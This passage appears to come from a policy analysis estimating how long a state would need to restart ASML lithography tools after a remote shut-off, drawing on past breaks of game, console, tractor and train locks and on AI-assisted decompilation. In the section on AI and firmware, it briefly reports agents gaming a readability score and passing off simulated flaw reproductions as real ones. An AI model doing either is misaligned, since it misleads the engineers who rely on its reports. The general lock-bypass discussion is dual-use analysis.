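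The method also assumes that locks fail independently, and in 2026 Denuvo's did not. Pirates developed a bypass that worked on many games at once, and TechSpot reported that major new releases were bypassed within hours. According to The FPS Review's *Denuvo Has Now Been Bypassed on Every Non-VR PC Game*, one game was available to pirates before its official launch day. A survival curve drawn in 2025 would have included games whose locks had lasted for years, and would not have shown that they were all about to be bypassed. Lithography tools of the same model would also share flaws.

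### What separates short-lived from long-lived locks

The clearest difference is between locks that run a check on the user's own machine and those that keep a needed function on the vendor's servers. PC Gamer expected that pirates would probably never crack Mortal Kombat 11 or The Division 2, because the games depended on online services, which made a crack especially difficult or pointless. Denuvo's later collapse does not contradict this, since getting past Denuvo does not replace what the publisher's servers provide.

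Signing and hidden start-up code do not reliably make a lock last longer. Bushing and colleagues compared the protections on the two older Xboxes, the Wii and the PlayStation 3. All four consoles had start-up code built into a chip and used public-key cryptography, the kind that firmware signatures rely on, but they lasted from one month to four years. *Playstation 3 Hacking* reports a "pretty clear correlation" between the quality of the security and the time needed to break it, though the later table has exceptions. Nintendo's GameCube, with only an encrypted start-up, held for 12 months. Apple's iPad, with signing and encryption throughout, held for a day, presumably because hackers had been practising on the iPhone for three years.

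Besides using signatures, Microsoft kept the Xbox One's first stage of start-up code to about 19 kilobytes and reviewed it heavily before building it permanently into the chip, which left little room for programming mistakes. Gaasedelen had to physically disturb the hardware instead of exploiting an ordinary bug. Such attacks also tend to require equipment and patience for each machine, so they remain hard to repeat after the first break.

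Several locks were defeated early because the maker let its own software get out, which a lock's design cannot prevent. The clearest examples are Nvidia's driver, the two unprotected games and the copies of Deere's dealer program.

An attacker's potential gain is harder to link to how quickly a lock is broken. Volckmann found that pirates did not crack expensive or well-reviewed games any faster than others. Miners had money at stake every day and still needed fifteen months. But the PlayStation 3's history suggests that skilled people may ignore a lock for years when they have no use for what it protects. The reward may mainly affect whether anyone seriously tries.

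A maker's ability to patch does more to limit how long a break works than to delay the break. Microsoft closed the flaw behind the 2024 exploit within weeks, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024), but consoles that kept the older software remained vulnerable. Owners who refuse updates can't play new games, which require them. Nintendo was less successful with the Wii. Bushing and colleagues counted nine firmware updates in three years, during which the program that hobbyists used to run their own software gained a million users. About 30 million of the 73 million Wiis sold had a flawed boot loader, the program that starts the rest of the system.

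### Rebuilding source code with AI

Much of the work in these cases was reading machine code, which AI has made far easier. Some of the best evidence comes from hobbyists who decompile video games. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decomp.dev, a website for such projects, announced in October 2026 that it was closing. Its administrator wrote that decompiling a moderately sized game used to take several active contributors years, but that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra had made it so easy that it was no longer possible to tell which of the site's projects humans were leading.

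TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* describes a developer who used 17 AI agents to rebuild a playable 2009 Call of Duty game from its compiled program. Projects to decompile GoldenEye 007, Super Smash Bros. Melee and Halo all reached major milestones within a few weeks. But in many such projects, volunteers had already spent five or six years on the code, and AI did the last part. Comparing the years before AI with the weeks after it would exaggerate how much AI sped up the work.

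These projects suit AI agents because a computer can check the result. In matching decompilation, the aim is to write source code that the original compiler turns into exactly the same bytes as the published program. An agent can write a function, compile it, compare the bytes and try again for hours without anybody reading its work. The programmer Simon Willison says this kind of work on another game, Snowboard Kids 2, sped up massively when its developer switched to Claude Opus 4.5 in a coding agent.

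Agents do worse when success is less precisely defined. According to *LLM Agent-Assisted Reverse Engineering with Quantitative Readability Metrics* (2026), agents told only to improve decompiled code lose focus over many rounds, introduce subtle errors and raise a single score in unintended ways. Even code that matches exactly may be hard for a person to follow. The administrator of decomp.dev complained about people who used AI only to raise a project's percentage.

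Match rates are lower on unfamiliar programs. *Echo* (2026) tested a system trained for matching decompilation on Mirai, malware compiled with settings outside the system's normal range. The system exactly matched 35.5% of the functions, 2.75 times the comparison method's rate. A general coding agent did worse than the same model given one function at a time. Hobbyists can do better because they often know which compiler a game's developers used and can keep trying for weeks. Someone unlocking a machine needs far less than a complete match, as the Polish hackers showed by finding a few values in the trains' memory.

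### Firmware without an answer key

An agent that has the original compiler can use the same exact test to check whether it has rebuilt firmware correctly, but it has no such test for whether a changed program will start the machine. To test that without the machine, an engineer has to run the firmware on an ordinary computer that imitates the missing hardware, a technique called rehosting.

*ReproBench* (2026) gave agents the public reference number of a known flaw in an internet-connected device and required them to show the flaw working. They did well at gathering information and analysing the firmware but had the most trouble with rehosting, where they scored 3.7 out of 20. In 45.3% of runs, they substituted a simulated reproduction for the real one. An engineer who believed such a result might load the change onto a real controller and damage it.

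*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (2026) describes researchers facing the same difficulty. An agent examining the firmware of real devices mistakenly reported blank Bluetooth encryption keys as a flaw. The agents also asked the humans to buy devices to test their findings on. A government holding a plant full of disabled machines could use those for testing, at the risk of ruining some of them.

Researchers are now using agents to look for flaws in the kind of lock that lasted longest. Most earlier systems looked for mistakes in how internet-connected devices handle incoming data. *Mjolnir* (2026) looks for flaws in root-of-trust firmware, the code a device relies on to verify everything else, and in the hardware's design files. Someone with a locked machine would not normally have those design files and would have to work from the finished chip.

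### Reading the older times today

Every dated industrial break happened before 2025, when people did nearly all of this reading themselves. How much faster the same job would go now depends on how much of it was reading. If a fraction *a* of the original time *T* went on understanding code, and AI makes that part *s* times faster, the new time is

*T* × (1 − *a* + *a*/*s*).

For the Polish trains, *T* was about 60 days. Nobody has published how much of that time went on understanding code. If it was half, and AI made that part ten times faster, the job would take 33 days, and even understanding the code instantly would leave 30 days of other work. If it was four-fifths, the same speedup would cut the job to 17 days.

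AI might have saved the same team more work after the first train started than before, because agents can compare the software versions of dozens of trains in parallel. Where a fleet's machines differ mainly in software, repeating a bypass on each additional machine may now take much less work than was recorded before 2025.

AI has changed the physical work less. Sick Codes would still have had to solder, though an AI model might have told him sooner where to look. The Xbox One's lock held for twelve years, and breaking it required experiments on real hardware, so that figure is a better guide than most of the older ones to how long locks will hold now.

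Long survival against human attackers is also weaker evidence of a lock's strength than it used to be, at least for software locks, because the AI models that attackers can use get cheaper and more capable each year. Makers can use the same models to find flaws before they sell a machine, or to fix them in updates. But a machine whose holder stopped accepting updates in 2024 still has whatever flaws its maker had missed by then.

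## Estimating how long a state would need for lithography tools

None of the dated cases involves a lithography tool, and ASML has published nothing about how it would disable one. Any estimate therefore has to start from one news report, how the tools work, and who would be trying to restart them.

### ASML's reported shut-off

On 21 May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and its largest EUV customer, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, had ways to disable EUV tools if China invaded Taiwan. According to the version TechCentral carried, ASML had reassured Dutch officials that it could disable the tools remotely, and the Dutch government had run simulations of an invasion. ASML can force a shut-off as part of the regular servicing and updates that EUV tools need. All these claims came from anonymous sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

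Other coverage added little. TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) also got no comment from ASML and said it was uncertain whether the company had this power. Data Center Dynamics noted that nobody had disclosed how the shutdown would work. It also wrote that ASML had installed a "kill switch" in a TSMC tool, but it was retelling the Bloomberg report, which doesn't mention anyone installing one.

ASML's statements since then have concerned monitoring. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that an EUV tool might be operating in China. Washington has published no evidence of this. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports the company's reply that a tool weighs about 180 tonnes and needs constant servicing, so hardly anyone could move or run one without ASML knowing. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, later said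 the company knew the location and operating status of every EUV tool. *ASML CEO富凯：我们注重商业信誉！彻查全球314台EUV光刻机后无一台在中国大陆* (快科技, 2026) counts 314 in operation and 26 retired, with none in mainland China. To know each tool's operating status, ASML must get regular data from a connection or from its engineers on site. This makes a remote shut-off more plausible but doesn't confirm that one exists.

There seems to be no public report of a remote shut-off for DUV tools, and China has no EUV tools. In November 2026, Fouquet said that ASML would lose "control" of its tools in China if it stopped servicing them, which suggests that it has no other way to control them. This is weak evidence, because he would be unlikely to reveal a secret shut-off.

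DUV tools seem to have some software limits. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) reports that a US rule of December 2024 restricted software that could "jailbreak" these tools into configurations useful for multi-patterning (printing one layer of a chip in several exposures to get finer features). Chinese engineers have reportedly continued to develop their own ways of making advanced chips on ASML's older equipment. This is the closest thing on the public record to a bypass of a software limit on a lithography tool, but there is no account of what the limit was or how long the work took.

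The biggest unknown is whether the shut-off works by command, by update or by withholding a renewal. A plant could block a command or an update by disconnecting its tools on the morning of the breakout, but this would not get around a withheld renewal. Other unknowns are whether a disabled tool loses any data it needs, whether each tool has its own key, and whether ASML has ever tested the shut-off on a working tool. The estimates below assume that somebody with authority over ASML orders the shut-off at once and that it reaches every tool. If either assumption fails, the lock adds no delay.

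### Harder than a tractor

ASML's millions of lines of code would take longer to search than a train's program, but an attacker needs to find only the part that enforces the lock, and AI has made that search much faster.

The links between controllers are a more serious obstacle. In a lithography tool, sensors detect tiny variations and other systems correct for them while the tool runs. ASML could make several controllers check one another, so that altering one would stop the rest. Even without these checks, a partly restarted tool might fail to run because one controller was getting unexpected readings from another. Engineers would then have trouble telling whether the lock or an ordinary fault was responsible. These problems lengthen the work of breaking the lock on the first tool, and may also lengthen the work on each later one.

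Each lithography tool needs stored corrections for its own optics and moving parts. If the shut-off leaves this calibration data intact, an unlocked tool might print well the same week. If the shut-off erases it, someone has to measure the tool again, and ASML employs most of the people who know how to do this.

An EUV tool sells for more than €200 million, so engineers could not afford to ruin several, as Sick Codes did with Deere's displays. TechSpot reported an unconfirmed rumour that staff in China took a DUV tool apart, could not put it back together and had to call in ASML's engineers, who worked out what had happened. If it is true, the same mistake after a shut-off would have been worse, because ASML's engineers would not have come. The fear of ruining a tool would slow every experiment, though engineers could do much of the early work on spare controllers, as the Polish team did.

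A state would also have few machines to practise on, since about 340 EUV tools have gone into service in total, according to 快科技. It would start with no published flaws to build on. A retired tool would be valuable because engineers could damage it without losing chip production.

### What a state has that a farmer lacks

A state can pay for several attempts at once. Suppose a single team's chance of success stays constant over time and it would need 12 months on average. Six teams working independently would get their first success after an average of 12 ÷ 6 = 2 months. The real gain would be smaller, because all six would face the same lock and might get stuck at the same step. Extra teams would not help if none of them could find a flaw in the lock.

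In countries that have EUV tools, some of the people who know how to run them already work in the plants. ASML has about 10,000 support engineers stationed with its customers, according to Gilli and colleagues, and trains each for close to a year. Bloomberg reported that some customers, including TSMC, have joint service contracts under which their own staff do part of the routine maintenance and can access the tools' systems. A government could hire these people or pressure those who live under its rule. China has far fewer people who know EUV tools, since ASML has never supplied one there. Tom's Hardware Italia (2025) reports that a secret Chinese state laboratory recruited former ASML staff from Europe, Taiwan, the United States and ASML's Chinese branch.

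Insiders can also bring files. Gore-Langton mentions a 2018 US court ruling that a competitor founded by former ASML employees had stolen ASML's secrets. A stolen copy of the right service program could replace a year of work on the lock. Copies of Deere's dealer software spared farmers similar work.

The state's most dependable advantage is that it chooses when to break out, so its engineers can start working on the lock long before ASML has any reason to activate it.

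### Four stages

The delay is the time from the shut-off until the last tool the state needs is back in production. The work has four stages, and the first comes before the shut-off.

Preparation gives the state a head start, *H*, measured in months of first-break work already done. *H* is usually shorter than the time spent preparing. ASML's engineers are in the plants day and night, and an agreement might add inspectors, so a small team working secretly on spare controllers might need a year to do three months' worth of work. Preparation can also shorten the later stages if the state copies calibration data, trains more teams or stockpiles parts.

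The first break, *F*, ends when one disabled tool starts. Recovery, *C*, is the time engineers then need to learn how to make usable chips with it. A tool that starts but places its patterns slightly wrong produces scrap. A 7 nm chip, which is a few generations behind the newest, goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and each pattern has to line up precisely with the ones below it. With DUV tools, the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each, which creates more chances for misalignment.

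Repetition covers the rest of the fleet. If *k* teams share *n* tools and each tool takes time *t*, including its own recalibration, this stage lasts (*n* ÷ *k*) × *t*. Adding the stages gives

delay = max(*F* − *H*, 0) + *C* + (*n* ÷ *k*) × *t*.

The "max" keeps the first term from going below zero, because a state that finishes the first break before the shut-off cannot use the spare time to speed up the other stages.

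Suppose the first break takes 4 months and the state has a 3-month head start, which leaves 1 month. Recovery takes no time because the tools kept their calibration data. Six teams share 60 tools and spend a week on each, which takes 10 weeks, or 2.3 months. The total is about 3.3 months.

Production would recover sooner than that figure suggests, because the teams return six tools to service every week. The average tool is idle for 1 month plus 5.5 weeks, so the state loses about 2.3 months of the fleet's output.

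The estimate should use the number of tools the state needs, which may be much smaller than the number it owns. China has several hundred DUV tools. Repeating the bypass on 300 of them would take six teams almost a year at one week per tool. But the American Enterprise Institute estimates that the 90 or so advanced DUV tools Chinese companies bought in 2024 could alone print far more wafers than Huawei needed for the 800,000 AI chips it reportedly shipped in 2025. A government that cared only about AI chips could unlock 60 tools first and use some of the others for practice and spare parts, which would also make it less afraid of breaking one.

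### Three kinds of lock

The example can be varied to cover a simple local check, keys held in protected hardware, or a shut-off that removes something the tool needs. In each case, six teams again share 60 tools and have a 3-month head start.

| | Simple local check | Hardware-held keys | Withheld function |
|---|---|---|---|
| First break | 2 months | 18 months | 6 months |
| Recovery | 2 weeks | 1 month | 24 months |
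| Time per tool | 1 day | 1 month | 1 month |
| Delay | 0.8 months | 26 months | 37 months |

The two months for a simple check come from the Polish trains. The other inputs are guesses, chosen to show how the stages interact.

With the simple check, the state has already broken it for the first time before the shut-off, and nearly all the remaining delay comes from readjusting the tools. ASML's shut-off would delay the state by less than a month.

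In the hardware case, each tool has its own key, and each key takes a month to extract. If all the tools shared one key, later tools would take a day each and the delay would fall from 26 months to about 16. The 18 months for the first break is the least certain number in the table. Protected hardware and signed software resisted attack for a year on some game consoles and for about twelve years on the Xbox One. If the first break took twelve years, the delay would be nearly thirteen years.

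In the last column, the withheld function is the calibration data, which the shut-off erases. Preparation shortens the delay most in this case. If the state had copied the data for every tool beforehand, recovery might take a month and each tool a week, and the delay would drop from 37 months to about 6. ASML could prevent the state from making a usable copy by keeping the data encrypted on the tool, or by having the tool fetch some of it from the Netherlands each time it starts. Customers would dislike depending on that connection, because an outage could leave an EUV tool idle, which is very expensive.

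### Which input matters most

The next table returns to the 3.3-month example and changes one input at a time.

| Input changed | From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First break | 4 months | 2 months | 2.3 months |
| First break | 4 months | 24 months | 23.3 months |
| Head start | 3 months | None | 6.3 months |
| Head start | 3 months | 12 months | 2.3 months |
| Recovery | None | 24 months | 27.3 months |
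| Time per tool | 1 week | 1 day | 1.3 months |
| Time per tool | 1 week | 1 month | 11 months |
| Teams | 6 | 20 | 1.7 months |
| Teams | 6 | 2 | 7.9 months |

Recovery and the first break can add the most time. Recovery is harder to forecast because the trains and trucks that were unlocked didn't need it, so those cases don't show how long it would take.

Each team has ten tools to unlock, so every extra week per tool adds ten weeks to the total recovery time. A state can shorten this by training more teams, but less easily if only a few people know how to do the work.

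A state can get its lithography tools running again sooner by accepting poor results. The American Enterprise Institute cites estimates that as few as 20% of the chips made with the 5 nm process of SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, work, and that the process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's. SMIC has kept developing the process anyway. A government in a breakout would probably tolerate results at least as poor, and might start using its tools again months before a commercial company would.

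Putting average values into the formula can also mislead. Suppose the first break is equally likely to take 2 months or 24, and the state has a 12-month head start. This stage then adds either no delay or 12 months, for an average of 6 months. Using the average first break of 13 months in the formula would give a delay of only 1 month. Someone planning a response to a breakout needs to know both possible delays.

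### Weeks or years

No expert seems to have published an estimate of how long a state would need to restart a disabled lithography tool. The published judgments are about copying one. Gilli and colleagues doubt that China could replicate ASML's EUV tools in time to matter for policy, even with an original to inspect. Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip* puts a Chinese prototype years from operation. Both are probably right, but a state restarting a disabled tool only has to restore a machine that was printing chips until it was disabled.

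That is the best argument for a delay of weeks. The tool may still contain everything it needs, and its operators are still in the building. The shut-off that Bloomberg described was meant for an invasion of Taiwan, where the attackers might find damaged plants and missing staff. ASML may never have intended it to withstand a host government with intact plants and a year's preparation. DUV tools may have no lock to defeat. Nikon, Canon and Chinese firms can repair such tools, according to 快科技's *ASML总裁急了：切断光刻机售后也没用 中国工厂依然能造芯* (2026), so they could also take over some of the upkeep.

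A state might need years because ASML could build a much better lock than any found on a tractor. ASML designs the controllers, its engineers visit every EUV tool, and it could add protection through updates long before any dispute. An agreement to limit AI chips would give it a reason to do so and probably several years' notice. It could give every tool its own well-protected key and release part of the calibration data only for a limited time. Attackers might then have to do delicate physical work on each tool, with hardly any tools to spare.

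For today's tools, the shorter estimate looks more likely, at least for the lock alone. No public evidence shows that ASML has built in anything like the Xbox One's protection, though the company would have good reason not to disclose it. The longer estimate fits a lock that someone has yet to design, test and install. A state that expected such a lock could refuse the updates that install it, so an agreement would need to require those updates, and the parties would have to accept the new lock while relations were still good.

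A state could also replace its disabled tools instead of unlocking them, which limits how much delay a lock on DUV tools can add. China plans to make five immersion DUV tools, the more advanced kind, in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to a news report on Euronext (2026). At 20 a year, it could replace 60 tools in three years. Gilli and colleagues consider these machines still at the development stage, so three years may be too short. But a government in a breakout would presumably expand production, and an experienced maker can work much faster, as ASML did when it produced 131 such tools in 2025. The delay from a lock on EUV tools has no comparable limit, because only ASML has made EUV tools that work in production.

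### Parts and service after the lock is gone

A lithography tool can still stop working for lack of a part after its software lock has been bypassed. If ASML left, it would immediately stop supplying parts, updates and skilled help, whether or not it had disabled any tools, and work on the software would not restore that supply. The formula leaves this out because it estimates only when the tools would return to production, not how long they would keep running.

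EUV tools would be affected first. Anonymous sources told Bloomberg that these tools quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. Gilli and colleagues describe a support engineer who found a barely perceptible warp in a cooling hose by touch. If the hose had burst, the whole tool would have stopped. A replacement team could learn to catch such faults, but partly from the ones it missed. DUV tools can run longer without service. The American Enterprise Institute says they need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides.

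Stripping some tools to repair others would slow the decline, as it did for Russian airlines. If 5% of the working tools broke down each month and none could be repaired, 54% (0.95¹²) would still be running after a year. If parts from each stripped tool could repair three others, the monthly loss would fall to 1.25%, and 86% would still be running after a year. The gain would be smaller if the same component wore out in every tool, because a stripped tool might have only one usable copy or none.

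The state could also buy parts elsewhere, at least for older tools. *Vragen van de leden Van der Burg en Kamminga* (2024), a set of parliamentary questions to Dutch ministers, cites a news report that at least 170 spare parts for ASML machines had reached Russia since the invasion of Ukraine, and that Russia was making chips for weapons on old ASML tools. SMIC has reportedly upgraded older DUV tools with refurbished modules from second-hand markets, according to TechSpot. Smugglers would find EUV parts much harder to get, because few plants own EUV tools and ASML tracks every tool.

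EUV tools also depend on other suppliers, who could join a cut-off. Gilli and colleagues note that a few mostly Japanese companies make nearly all the light-sensitive chemicals used in volume EUV production, and that Tokyo Electron has essentially the whole market for the machines that apply and develop them. A state could stockpile some of these chemicals before a breakout, but they would eventually run out, and a plant would need to test a new supplier's product with the tool for a long time before relying on it.

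Toolmakers have already withdrawn service from some plants without disabling any tools. Bits&Chips reported that American rules barred US equipment makers from servicing their most advanced products in China, and Fouquet says that plants have kept running after other makers withdrew. How well they run is not public. According to Silicon Canals, a bill that would extend the ban to ASML's servicing of its immersion DUV tools cleared a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026. It was still a proposal in November. If it passes, the output of China's plants over the following year or two would give the first good measurement of how fast a large fleet of lithography tools declines from the loss of servicing alone.
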